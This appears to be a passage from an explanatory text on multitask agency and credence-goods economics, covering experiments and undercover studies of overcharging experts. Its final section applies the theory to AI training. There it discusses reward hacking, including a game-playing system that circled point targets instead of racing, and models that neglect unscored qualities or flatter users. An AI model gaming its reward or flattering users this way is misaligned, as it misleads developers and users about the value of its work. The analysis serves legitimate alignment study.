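Another remedy is to let the worker own whatever they might neglect. A worker who owns the machine pays for any damage to it, so a high rate per part is much less likely to lead to misuse. The rate may even have to be high, because an owner might otherwise be too gentle with the machine and make too few parts. Holmstrom and Milgrom see this pattern in fast food, where the large chains ran some restaurants themselves and franchised others that were otherwise very similar. Franchisees paid the chain at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay.

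Employers can also reduce the competition for a worker's time by banning other activities. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that bans should be strictest where performance is hardest to measure. A rule against personal phone calls makes more sense for a clerk on a fixed wage than for a salesperson on commission, who already loses money by spending work time on private business. The rigid rules of a bureaucracy may therefore be a sensible response to work that nobody can measure well. An employer may also do better to ban a worthwhile activity that tempts people to spend too much time on it than a less valuable one that does not.

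The evidence fits this part of the theory but does not confirm the details. Research on the electronics industry found that firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff than use independent representatives where individual sales were hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two explanations, either of which would produce this pattern. An employer may want to own the customer goodwill that salespeople build up, or to stop them from selling other companies' products.

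### Dividing tasks between workers

If rewarding a worker for parts harms the machine only because the same worker also maintains it, the employer can give the two tasks to different people. Suppose two workers are each willing to work 40 hours for a fixed wage, and the factory needs 40 hours of maintenance. If both workers do both tasks and care only about their total hours, any bonus for parts will draw both away from maintenance. If one worker does only maintenance on a fixed wage, the employer can pay the other by the part. The second worker might then work 50 hours, and the maintenance would still get done.

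Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a more general version, in which an employer divides many small tasks between two identical workers. They show that the workers should never share responsibility for a task, because both would then bear the risk of errors in measuring it, and that one worker should take all the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other all the hardest. The worker with the hard-to-measure tasks should have a lighter workload and weaker incentives.

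Workers put their effort wherever it pays best, so an employer who wants someone to do several paid tasks has to offer the same reward for effort on each. If one of those tasks is hard to measure, a strong reward for it will make the worker's pay depend heavily on luck. The employer saves money by grouping the hard-to-measure tasks into a job with low rates for everything. To do this, the employer can rank tasks by how noisy their measures are, relative to the attention each task needs, and split the list at a single point into two jobs.

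A school could do this by paying one teacher by test results to drill basic skills and another a fixed salary to teach higher-level thinking. But many tasks cannot be separated like this. A worker on piece rates can usually go faster by being less careful, and a manager cannot assign the speed to one person and the care to another. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to regroup tasks. The model also assumes that measurement errors are unrelated across tasks. If the same bad luck affects two tasks, giving them to different workers lets the employer compare their results and discount the luck.

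Making one person solely responsible can also have a drawback. Corts (2007) considers a firm whose workers each do both selling and customer care but are paid only for their own sales. They bear less risk than if their pay also depended on their colleagues. However, with only one measure per worker, the firm cannot adjust the balance between the two tasks. It can change the incentive to sell by raising or lowering the commission, but it cannot reward customer care separately.

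### Precise measures of the wrong thing

The measure so far has counted some useful work and missed other work, but a measure can also reward useless work. Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) showed that pay based on something other than the principal's real objective generally fails to produce the best result, even if the agent does not mind risk.

Gibbons presents a simple version of Baker's later work on the same problem. The agent's work is worth *f*₁*t*₁ + *f*₂*t*₂ on average, while the measure shows *g*₁*t*₁ + *g*₂*t*₂. The cost of effort is ½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂², so the tasks do not compete, and the agent does not mind risk. The best pay rate is

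*a* = (*f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂) / (*g*₁² + *g*₂²) = (|*f*| / |*g*|)·cos θ

Here *f* is an arrow showing how much each task contributes to value, and *g* is an arrow showing how much each task contributes to the measure. |*f*| and |*g*| are their lengths, and θ is the angle between them. The ratio of the lengths only adjusts for scale, since the employer should pay less per point if the measure rises by many points for little value. The cosine shows how closely the measure is aligned with value. It is 1 if the tasks raise the measure in proportion to their value, and 0 if paying for the measure adds no value. In this model, the best contract achieves cos² θ of the gain possible if the employer could pay for value directly.

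Suppose a consultant can spend effort on analysis, *t*₁, or on padding, *t*₂. Each unit of effort on analysis adds 1 to the report's value, and padding adds nothing. But the client pays by the page, and a unit of effort on padding produces three times as many pages. The value is therefore *t*₁, while the measure is *t*₁ + 3*t*₂. Even the best pay rate, 1/10, achieves only 10% of the possible gain. At a rate of 1, the consultant would put one unit of effort into analysis and three into padding, producing a report worth 1 with effort that costs 5. Counting pages more carefully would not help, because the page count is already accurate.

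According to Gibbons, Baker used this model to clear up a common confusion about performance measures. A measure should be judged by the actions it encourages, and its past correlation with the value of the work can be a poor guide to those. For example, a division's earnings may move closely with its company's share price simply because the business cycle affects both. But a manager who is paid for earnings has a reason to neglect investments that take years to pay off, even though the share price would reflect their value.

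Misalignment can also arise when the agent knows more than the principal about which work is needed, as when a mechanic knows which cars need a repair and their owners don't. Holmstrom and Milgrom find this in Baker's original model, where the agent works hard on the wrong occasions. They point out that the mathematics is the same as for several tasks, because one can treat effort in each situation as a separate task.

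The American retailer Sears used to pay its car mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorized. Sears could presumably measure those profits accurately, but a needless repair counted as much as a necessary one. According to an account Gibbons cites, mechanics misled customers into authorizing unnecessary work until California officials prepared to close Sears's whole repair business in the state. Sears abolished the commissions in 1992.

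### Agents who care about the unmeasured work

When no better measure is available, an employer can base part of the pay on a supervisor's opinion, or look for people who will do the unmeasured work anyway. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) models managers who use private information to divide resources between a goal the firm measures well and one it measures poorly. In this model, firms do best by hiring managers biased towards the poorly measured goal. The firm can then tie pay strongly to the well-measured goal and rely on the managers' own preferences to protect the other. Chaigneau suggests that this could explain why companies committed to environmental and social goals often hire chief executives who care about those goals but base little of the executives' pay on them.

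The multitask formula suggests a similar reason. If a worker already takes good care of the machine out of pride, a little more care is usually worth less to the employer, so B₂ is small. Paying per part then does less damage, and the best rate is higher. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for investors choosing a manager, finding that one biased towards the worse-measured activity may be better than one who shares their priorities exactly.

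Such preferences are also hard to measure. A job applicant who knows that the factory wants people who love machines has an incentive to claim to love them. If the employer believes the claim and sets a high rate for parts, the worker may badly neglect the machine.

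## Do real experts and workers behave as the two theories predict?

Dishonest service is hard to study in real markets because usually only another expert can tell which treatment a client needed. In a laboratory, the experimenters know because they choose the client's problem. In 2011, Dulleck and colleagues ran the first large experiment on credence goods, with 936 students. They used the numbers from the worked market, with a cure worth 10 and treatments that cost 2 and 6. Half the students played experts, who posted prices, learned what their client needed, and chose a treatment and a bill on a computer screen. Each point was worth 25 cents. Groups of four experts and four clients played for 16 rounds.

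The experiment had sixteen versions, one for every combination of outcome liability, input verifiability, reputation and competition. In the basic versions, the computer paired each client with a random, anonymous expert in every round. Experts and clients each got 1.6 points if they did not trade. Selfish experts should therefore stay out of an unprotected market, where the highest price that clients would accept leaves a profit of only 1 point.

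| Protection | Possible gain achieved (predicted) | Possible gain achieved (actual) | Clients who traded | Undertreatment | Overtreatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 18% | 45% | 53% | 6% | 88% |
| Input verifiability | 100% | 16% | 50% | 60% | 5% | Impossible |
| Outcome liability | 100% | 84% | 82% | Impossible | 2% | 75% |
| Both | 100% | 81% | 82% | Impossible | 3% | Impossible |

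The gains here are what both sides get beyond what they would get by not trading. The undertreatment rate covers only clients with a big problem, and the overtreatment rate covers only clients with a small one.

Outcome liability worked almost as well as predicted, but input verifiability made no significant difference to trade, undertreatment or the total gain. Experts who could bill only for work they had done still did too little. Without outcome liability, clients earned about 1 point per round, so they would have been better off staying out of the market. They were slow to learn this. After a sufficient treatment, 57% of clients traded again in the next round, compared with 32% after undertreatment.

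These results led Dulleck and Kerschbamer to withdraw their advice to have the mechanic leave the replaced part in the trunk. The 2011 paper says leaving the part there cannot be an effective remedy.

### Why input verifiability failed

Input verifiability is supposed to work through equal markups, but experts posted them only about 4% of the time. The most common price list under input verifiability, at 38%, was 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. These prices look fair because, if the expert is honest, the expert and the client each earn 4 from a small problem and 2 from a big one. But the expert earns 4 on any cheap treatment and only 2 on any expensive one, and so earns more by undertreating.

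Even experts who posted equal markups gave the expensive treatment to 40% of the clients who needed only the cheap one. Envy may be the reason, because under the most common equal-markup prices, 4 and 8, overtreating a client with a small problem leaves the expert and the client with 2 each. But experts posted these prices only 17 times, so they provide little evidence.

Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2016) tested this explanation in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, using new experiments designed to reveal experts' motives from the treatments they chose. Fewer than a quarter behaved as the standard model assumes, putting their own income first and the client's second. A large majority acted as if they cared about the total gain or disliked unequal incomes, and a minority were spiteful. This mixture can explain why service was better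 than predicted when clients had no protection and worse than predicted under input verifiability.

The experts behind these averages also differed widely. When clients had neither protection, 13 of the 48 experts (27%) gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, although curing a big problem cost them 4 points more than undertreating it. Another 13 gave every client the cheap treatment and billed for the expensive one.

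### Reputation, competition and uncertain diagnoses

In the versions with reputation, clients could recognize experts they had dealt with before. When clients had neither protection, reputation increased trade from 45% to 63% and cut overcharging from 88% to 62%. Undertreatment stayed about the same, at 56%, so clients trusted experts more without getting better treatment. When clients had either protection, reputation had no significant effect on trade or the total gain.

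Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with experiments on experience goods by Huck and colleagues, where reputation helped a great deal. One possible reason is that buyers of an experience good always find out if the seller cheated them, whereas a client with a small problem never learns what the expert would have done about a big one. The students also saw only their own history with each expert, not other clients' histories.

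Letting clients choose between experts lowered prices by about 2 points and brought far more clients into the market. But the total gain did not rise when there was neither input verifiability nor outcome liability, because experts undertreated 73% of clients with big problems. Under input verifiability, competition raised the realized share of the possible gain from 16% to 34%. Under outcome liability, it roughly doubled clients' earnings but lowered prices so far that the average expert would have earned more by staying out of the market.

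In all these versions, experts knew for certain what was wrong. In *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets. An experiment* (2023, revised February 2026), Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues varied how accurate the diagnosis was in an experiment with 576 students. Experts followed the diagnosis 77% of the time when it was always right, and 70% of the time when it was right in only seven cases out of ten. The drop may reflect caution rather than dishonesty. If accuracy had been just below 65%, the best policy would have been to ignore the diagnosis and give everyone the expensive treatment, so a cautious expert might reasonably have done that at 70% accuracy too.

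In another version, experts chose how accurate a diagnosis to pay for. The expensive treatment cost 60 points to provide, and the cheap one 20. A perfect diagnosis cost 10 points and would have reduced the average cost of curing a client from 60 to 46, including the diagnosis. Experts chose a perfect diagnosis only 14% of the time and no diagnosis 18% of the time. Their median choice was 80% accuracy. Clients could not see how much accuracy an expert had paid for, so this choice resembles the hidden effort that makes diagnosis so hard to pay for in the theory.

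Equal markups also didn't work best in an experiment where diagnoses cost money and could be wrong. Experts paid a penalty of 50 if they undertreated a client, which gave them a reason to choose the expensive treatment as a precaution. They followed the diagnosis about 12 percentage points more often when the cheap treatment had the larger markup than when the markups were equal. Insurance, which covered the whole price in return for a fixed premium, made experts slightly less likely to follow the diagnosis or pay for an accurate one, but it increased the total gain because more clients traded.

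### Undercover clients

Experts with years of training might behave differently from students. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a laboratory experiment in which professional car mechanics supplied more unnecessary services than other participants, possibly out of habits learned in training.

Dulleck and colleagues also suggest why overtreatment was rare in their experiment but seems to be the main problem in medicine. The students set their own prices, and nearly always chose ones that favoured the cheap treatment. Doctors often work with prices set by someone else, their diagnoses are uncertain, and they may be sued for doing too little. Insurers usually pay the bill.

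Researchers can study working experts by sending them undercover clients with a known problem. Taxi rides suit this method because a driver can hardly misdiagnose a passenger's destination and a detour is easy to measure. Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) used it in Athens for *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* Three passengers took taxis from the same stand to the same destination, one or two minutes apart. One named only the destination, in Greek. Another also said, in Greek, that he did not know the city, and the third said the same in English. Fares follow the same rules all over Greece, so drivers could expect a Greek visitor to know the tariff but not the route, and a foreigner to know neither. The researchers recorded each route with hidden GPS devices and used the recordings to calculate the correct fare.

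The full study in *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) covered 348 taxi rides on 16 routes. Drivers made at least a short detour on about 45% of rides and charged more than the correct fare for the distance on 11%. Detours were, on average, about twice as long for visitors, both foreign and domestic, as for locals. Drivers overcharged about a fifth of foreigners, compared with around 5% of other passengers. They therefore tended to cheat in whichever way the passenger seemed least able to notice.

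Drivers made detours more often than they overcharged, although theory suggests they would rather overcharge, since a false bill uses no petrol. Detours may have been more common because a driver can blame one on traffic but has no such excuse for charging the wrong tariff.

The study also tested whether drivers cheated richer passengers more. In the first 174 rides, drivers seemed to take passengers in suits on longer detours and overcharge them slightly more than passengers in casual clothes. *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), the published version, covered twice as many rides and found no apparent effect of income.

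Experts also charge more when someone else is paying. In a later taxi experiment, drivers overcharged more often, and by larger amounts, when they believed the passenger would not bear the cost, but did not make significantly more detours. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter found a similar effect in computer repairs in 2016. Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016) reported that they sent undercover customers with identical computers, each with the same faulty memory module, to 61 Austrian shops. Half of the customers said they had insurance. The average bill was about €70 without insurance and more than 80% higher with it. Most of the difference came from needless parts and inflated working time.

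Health care is harder to test this way, because dentists and doctors can make honest mistakes. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent the same patient, with the same X-ray, to 180 Swiss dentists. He had slight decay confined to the enamel of a tooth. Under Swiss guidelines it should not be filled, and four independent dentists agreed. Fifty of the dentists (28%) recommended unnecessary treatment, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs.

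The dentists who recommended fillings proposed between one and six, and their cost estimates covered 13 different teeth in total. Fraud could explain this disagreement, but so could poor judgement or different views of when decay needs a filling.

The evidence on appointments suggests a financial motive more clearly. For each extra day a patient had to wait for the next free appointment, the chance of an unnecessary recommendation fell by more than a percentage point. This supports Dulleck and Kerschbamer's advice to choose an expert with a long queue. Neither a dentist's general price level nor the number of dentists in the area made a significant difference. However, the researchers did not assign waiting times at random, so the explanation may be that good dentists attract longer queues.

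Car repair seems to be worse. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, more than half of the repairs mechanics made in Henry Schneider's undercover study were unnecessary. Mechanics also missed faults that did need repair. Schneider presented some undercover drivers as potential regular customers and others as one-time customers, but the prospect of repeat business did not significantly improve the service. He acknowledged that incompetence might explain some of the bad repairs. A mechanic who misses real faults and also makes unnecessary repairs may well be incompetent, since a competent but dishonest one would presumably charge for fixing the real faults too.

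Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report an even worse result from India, where undercover clients asked agents for advice on life insurance. As few as 5% of the recommendations were suitable, and agents commonly favoured products that paid them a higher commission.

### How much information helps clients

Knowledgeable clients seem to get better service. In a Swiss study that Dulleck and colleagues cite, the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to have one of seven major operations. But doctors and their relatives may differ from other people in health and habits, so this comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from unnecessary surgery.

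Experiments avoid this difficulty by changing only what the client appears to know. Gottschalk and colleagues describe one in Chinese hospitals, where doctors earned kickbacks on the drugs they prescribed. Students posing as patients all reported the same flu-like symptoms. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to 64% of those who said nothing more, but to only 39% of those who hinted that they knew about inappropriate antibiotic use.

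A similar hint did not significantly change what the Swiss dentists recommended. In half of the visits, the patient said he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give opinions and was waiting for a reply. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that what someone reads about antibiotics and flu applies to any case of flu, whereas judging a tooth requires examining it. Clients can probably check expert work more easily when a general rule settles the case.

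In *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) tested what happens when clients try to make the diagnosis themselves. They bought 12 identical laptops in perfect condition and pushed the memory modules slightly out of their slots. The laptops then showed a black screen and beeped when switched on. A technician who opened one would see the problem at once and could fix it by pushing the modules back in. Someone who looked up the beeps online would find two possible causes, a problem with the memory or with the main board.

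The researchers took these laptops to repair shops in five German cities. Customers who correctly suggested that the memory was the cause paid about as much as those who suggested nothing, while customers who guessed wrongly paid substantially more. Setting a low price limit, in line with the correct guess, did not save customers much either. Setting a high limit, in line with the wrong guess, more than doubled the average bill, though it stayed far below the limit.

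Customers cannot tell which of their guesses about the problem are right, so on average they lose money by mentioning them. A shop that hears a wrong guess learns that the customer expects a large bill and doesn't know what is wrong. Telling a shop about an earlier visit to another expert does not seem to help either. Kerschbamer and colleagues cite another German experiment in which this neither lowered the price nor made a successful repair more likely.

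Other customers' reviews were more useful. In a second round of the experiment, shops with better ratings charged less for the same repair, even though reviewers wrote mainly about friendliness and whether the repair had worked. Ratings based on what customers could see were therefore a fair guide to whether a shop's prices were fair, which they couldn't see. This held only for reviews that Yelp classed as trustworthy. Among the reviews it filtered out as less reliable, better ratings went with higher prices, perhaps because dishonest shops are more likely to fake their reviews.

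Customers' approval can also reward the wrong thing. Drivers in California must get their cars through an emissions inspection, and they choose the inspector. Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, found that they were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. This gives inspectors a strong reason to please customers, even by passing cars that should fail.

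### Rewarding part of a job

To test multitask agency theory, researchers have to measure work that the employer does not. Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer did this in Kenya with a separate exam. Their study *Teacher Incentives* (2010) covered 100 rural primary schools, and they randomly chose half for a prize scheme. Teachers could win prizes worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary if their pupils did well in the official district exams, and absent pupils counted against them.

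Scores rose on the exams that determined the prizes, and more pupils sat them. Scores did not rise significantly on a separate exam with no prizes attached. Teachers held more test preparation sessions, but they did not come to school more often or set more homework. They seem to have aimed their effort at the measure rather than at learning. The theory also predicts that rewarding one task will make workers neglect others. The evidence for that is weaker, because teachers did not cut back on homework or attendance.

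Factory work provides a more direct test. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018), Fuhai Hong, Tanjim Hossain, John List and Migiwa Tanaka offered workers in Chinese factories a bonus for each extra unit they produced. They recorded the quantity and quality of the work in more than 2,200 observations of 126 workers. The bonus increased output but reduced quality, as the theory predicts when the two compete for effort. The effect was much stronger among workers who normally earned a flat wage than among those on piece rates, who already had a reason to put speed before quality.

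Publishing scores can have the same effect as paying for them. In 2002, the American government began to publish quality measures for nursing homes. Susan Feng Lu found in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (2012) that the published aspects of care improved while the unpublished ones got worse. A nursing home can move a nurse's time from one task to another fairly easily, so these tasks were probably substitutes.

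Surgeons can also improve their scores by choosing different patients. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates after heart bypass surgery. The reports adjusted for how ill the patients were, but surgeons see risks that such adjustments miss. *Is More Information Better?* (2003), by David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite, compared elderly heart patients in these states with those elsewhere. Surgeons in the two states shifted towards healthier patients. Costs rose and outcomes worsened, particularly for the sickest patients. Baker's point about private information applies here, because surgeons used what they knew about each patient to improve their scores instead of the care.

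Some bonus schemes have done no visible damage to unrewarded work. In *Can You Get What You Pay For?* (2010), Kathleen Mullen, Richard Frank and Meredith Rosenthal studied a large programme in California that paid groups of doctors for meeting quality targets. They compared rewarded and unrewarded aspects of care before and after it began, using doctors outside the programme as a control group, and found neither a major improvement in care nor any notable disruption. Perhaps the unrewarded work did not compete with the rewarded work, but a simpler explanation is that the payments were too small to change much of what doctors did, so doctors had little reason to neglect unrewarded work.

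That explanation does not cover the experiments in *Carrots That Look Like Sticks* (2015) by Omar Al-Ubaydli, Steffen Andersen, Uri Gneezy and John List. They found that when workers did not know how well the employer could monitor them, piece rates could increase quantity without lowering quality, and could even improve quality. This fits their suggestion that workers take a piece rate as a sign of good monitoring. Factory employees probably know from experience what their inspectors catch, which may be why Hong and colleagues got the opposite result.

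### Predicted and actual behaviour

The credence goods model predicts which incentives make cheating more common better than it predicts how common cheating will be. A selfish expert in the unprotected laboratory market would have undertreated every client with a big problem, but 47% of those who traded got the right treatment. In Athens, about four in five foreigners paid the correct fare for the distance, although any driver could have tried to charge them more. The laboratory gives better evidence of honesty because the experts there were anonymous and earned less by being honest, while a taxi driver may also be afraid of the police.

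The model errs in the other direction when it assumes that experts will do the right thing if cheating earns them no more. Many do, but envy or caution is enough to make others choose the wrong treatment. Outcome liability does not depend on this assumption, which is probably why it was the protection that worked in the laboratory. However, it is hard to enforce in many real markets.

The comparison is less exact for multitask agency theory, because the theory does not specify in advance which tasks compete. The losses were clearest where people could easily shift their effort, as in factories and nursing homes, or turn away difficult cases, as in heart surgery. The Californian doctors and the workers in Al-Ubaydli and colleagues' experiments show that such losses are not inevitable. An employer can find out whether a new bonus causes them by checking a sample of the unrewarded work before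 and after introducing the bonus, if somebody can judge that work.

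## Does a theory of paid agents apply to a trained model?

A developer who rewards a model for passing tests is in much the same position as an employer who pays workers for each part they make. Both reward what they can measure and hope the rest gets done. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function, the rule that turns a model's behaviour into a score, with a contract. An ideal contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every situation, but real contracts have gaps, and most of the reasons for those gaps have a counterpart in AI training.

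| Why contracts leave things out | Why rewards leave things out |
|---|---|
| The parties cannot foresee every situation | Designers overlook side effects |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Design and engineering are costly |
| Nobody can describe the matter clearly or prove it to a court | No known method can teach it to the model |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward |
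| A court can fill the gaps later | A third party can fill the gaps later |

OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such failures as routine and largely unavoidable, so they want researchers to look for the best incomplete reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

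Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield then apply multitask theory. Fetching coffee is really two tasks, getting the coffee and not hurting anyone on the way, though a designer may think of it as one. It is fairly easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but hard to reward it for letting other drivers in, so a strong reward for arriving quickly could make the car less cooperative. They conclude that designers may have to make that reward weaker than they could, and that it is sometimes better not to reward an easily measured outcome at all. The homeowner who pays a builder a fixed fee, with no bonus for finishing on time, does the same thing.

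A weaker reward does not affect a trained model in quite the same way that lower pay affects a worker. A worker weighs pay against effort, so a lower rate leads to less effort. If training only maximises the score, halving every score does not change which behaviour scores best. A weaker reward matters only if training also includes a competing objective, such as a reward for another quality or a penalty for moving away from the original model.

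Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that workers should own what they might neglect. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose rewarding an AI system for the wider results of its work. For example, a social network could reward its photo-tagging system for the size of the network, advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity, as well as for correct tags. But these results have many causes, so the effect of any one tag would be very hard to detect.

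### How much harm an omission can do

The more elaborate models of incomplete rewards assume that the things people care about compete for resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine that maximizes a reward based on only some of them. Once the machine reaches the limit of what is possible, it can improve one attribute only by making another worse.

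Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best result is 5 for each, a total of 20. Suppose the designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. If no attribute can fall below zero, the machine ends up with about 7.1 for each of those two and zero for the others, a total of 14.1. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start from a site with high diversity and well-being, total value rises at first but eventually falls below its starting level, whichever two attributes the designers reward.

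They prove two general results. The first is that if the machine's optimization settles down, every unrewarded attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because if one were any higher, the machine could lower it and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. This may be harmless if the lowest level is tolerable. The second is that total value eventually falls below any given level, provided that some unrewarded attribute can fall far enough and that going too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. This last condition is likely to hold when each further improvement in an attribute adds less value or takes more resources than the one before.

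Designers could stop the machine from changing the unrewarded attributes, but they may not know what all of them are. They could also keep revising the reward so that it always covers the attributes that currently give the most value for the resources they need. This works if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up.

Designers can also limit how strongly the machine optimizes the reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under fairly general conditions, a suitable reward can improve on the starting point even if it contains very little information about what the designer wants, as long as the machine does not optimize it too strongly. Developers already do something like this when they penalize a model for straying from its original behaviour or stop training early.

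### A multitask model of training

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, go further and argue that neglect of unscored qualities is inevitable. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the developer wanted. Their main result rests on four axioms, which they think no alignment researcher should deny:

- The quality of an output has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
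- The evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does.
- The model's behaviour responds to the evaluation, since otherwise training would be pointless.
- The model has a limited budget of effort to divide among the qualities.

They also assume that each quality improves with the effort devoted to it, but by less and less. The model then acts as if each quality had an effective weight:

- λ*r*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ if the evaluation scores it
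- (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ if the evaluation does not score it

Here *w*ᵢ is what the quality is worth to the developer and *r*ᵢ is its weight in the reward. The alignment gap, λ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the reward, rather than the developer's real goals, drives the model's behaviour. Wang and Huang divide each effective weight by *w*ᵢ to get a distortion index. The index is always 1 − λ for unscored qualities and higher for scored ones.

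Their Proposition 1 compares how the model divides its effort with the ideal division of the same budget. If every quality gets some effort in both cases, the model puts less than the ideal amount into every unscored quality, and its output is worth less. The proof relies on unscored qualities having the lowest index. If the model gave one of them at least the ideal effort, it would have to give every scored quality more than the ideal, so the total would exceed the budget.

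Suppose there are two qualities, each with a true weight of 0.5, and the evaluation scores only the first, with *r*₁ = 1. Each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, the total effort is 1, and λ is 0.6. The effective weights are 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 for the first quality and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for the second, so the distortion indexes are 1.6 and 0.4. The best effort on each quality is proportional to the square of its effective weight, so the first gets 16 times as much effort as the second.

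| | Ideal division | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on the scored quality | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Effort on the unscored quality | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Level of the scored quality | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Level of the unscored quality | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Value of the output | 0.71 | 0.61 |

An employer can rarely work out exactly what a performance measure rewards, but a developer can often calculate how a reward model responds to each quality of an answer. Wang and Huang therefore hope to use the index to predict problems before a model is deployed. For example, if human raters cannot tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a wrong but pleasing one, the reward will give too much weight to pleasing the user, and the index predicts that the model will flatter users.

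The index works better as a ranking than as an absolute measure. Wang and Huang state that a scored quality gets too much effort whenever its index is above 1. But if the evaluation in the example scored both qualities, with weights of 2 and 1, the indexes would be 2.8 and 1.6, and the model can't put too much of a fixed budget into both. The second quality would get only about a quarter of the effort instead of half.

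### Is the neglect inevitable?

Wang and Huang call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", but the result needs stronger assumptions than the four axioms. The second axiom allows any summary of quality as the evaluation, including a single grade that reflects both qualities equally. A model trained on that grade would divide its effort ideally. The model neglects the second quality because the formula for effective weights gives that quality no weight in the reward. Real grades often leave things out, but that depends on the grader and does not follow from compressing quality into one number.

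The same point weakens Wang and Huang's argument that the problem grows as models use more tools. They assume that each tool adds at least one quality to check, and that many pairs of tools add another. If every pair does, 10 tools create 55 qualities and 100 tools create 5,050. A developer who can check three qualities per tool would then cover 55% of them with 10 tools but only 6% with 100. However, this calculation counts every quality equally, and a good test of the final result may catch many faulty combinations without listing them. Wang and Huang reply that a single overall score provides only one dimension of feedback, but that is enough if the score rises and falls with the value of the work.

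A more important assumption is that each quality depends only on its own effort. With a fixed total effort, this makes all qualities compete, so the neglect is built in. Wang and Huang acknowledge that effort on one quality may also improve another, but say that this only reduces the distortion unless the overlap is perfect. In the example, however, the distortion disappears if half of any effort on the scored quality also counts towards the unscored one. The trained model then puts all its effort into the scored quality, but that is also the ideal choice. The scored quality reaches 1 and the unscored one 0.71, as high as under the even split in the original example. If only a tenth of the effort carries over, the output is worth 0.66 instead of the ideal 0.73.

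Wang and Huang use "complementarity" in a different sense, to claim that scoring more qualities and reducing λ each make the other more useful. Their model doesn't let effort on one quality make another easier. But the example suggests that the two remedies are substitutes. Scoring both qualities equally would recover the lost 0.10 when λ is 0.6, but less than 0.004 when λ is 0.1. The inequality they give for complementarity also implies that the remedies are substitutes.

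Proposition 1 compares the trained model with an ideal one, so it does not predict that training makes unscored qualities worse. Suppose the model had only 0.1 units of useful effort before training, evenly divided. The unscored quality would have been 0.22 before training and is 0.24 after, which is a slight improvement but still far below the ideal.

### How a model differs from a worker

Human agents have their own preferences, and employers pay them to put the employer's interests first. An AI system can also come into conflict with its designer, because the stated reward it pursues may differ from what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the system's goal is supposed to come from its designer, which is why it seems at first to need no incentive to behave well.

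A reward also has a more lasting effect on a model than pay has on a worker. A salesperson who loses a commission can go back to looking after customers the next day. Developers usually freeze a model's parameters before releasing it, so the model receives no further rewards but keeps its habits from training. These lasting habits make λ hard to measure. Wang and Huang suggest comparing the model's behaviour during evaluation with its behaviour at other times. A model that has thoroughly learned to neglect an unscored quality would neglect it in both cases, and the comparison would wrongly suggest that λ is zero.

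Lasting habits can also be an advantage. An employer who cannot measure how well workers look after machines has to find workers who already take pride in doing so, whereas a developer can try to train a similar disposition into a model. Some of that disposition may develop without special effort. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe someone hired to carry boxes across a room, who will walk around a vase even if the contract does not mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. Language models learn from a large body of human writing before they are rewarded for particular tasks, so they have probably picked up many of these unwritten rules.

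A developer also doesn't have to compensate a model for risk, so there is no reason to weaken the reward when the measure is noisy. Random scoring errors slow training, but the developer can make up for them by collecting more scores. As in the factory example, removing risk from Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula strengthens the reward and increases neglect.

The most important difference may be that training builds skill. Multitask theory takes workers' abilities as given and describes how they divide their effort. A model that practises checkable problems may learn to plan, or to notice its own mistakes, and these skills could also help with work that nobody scores. But it may also learn shortcuts that make its other work worse, and neither effect involves dividing a fixed amount of effort.

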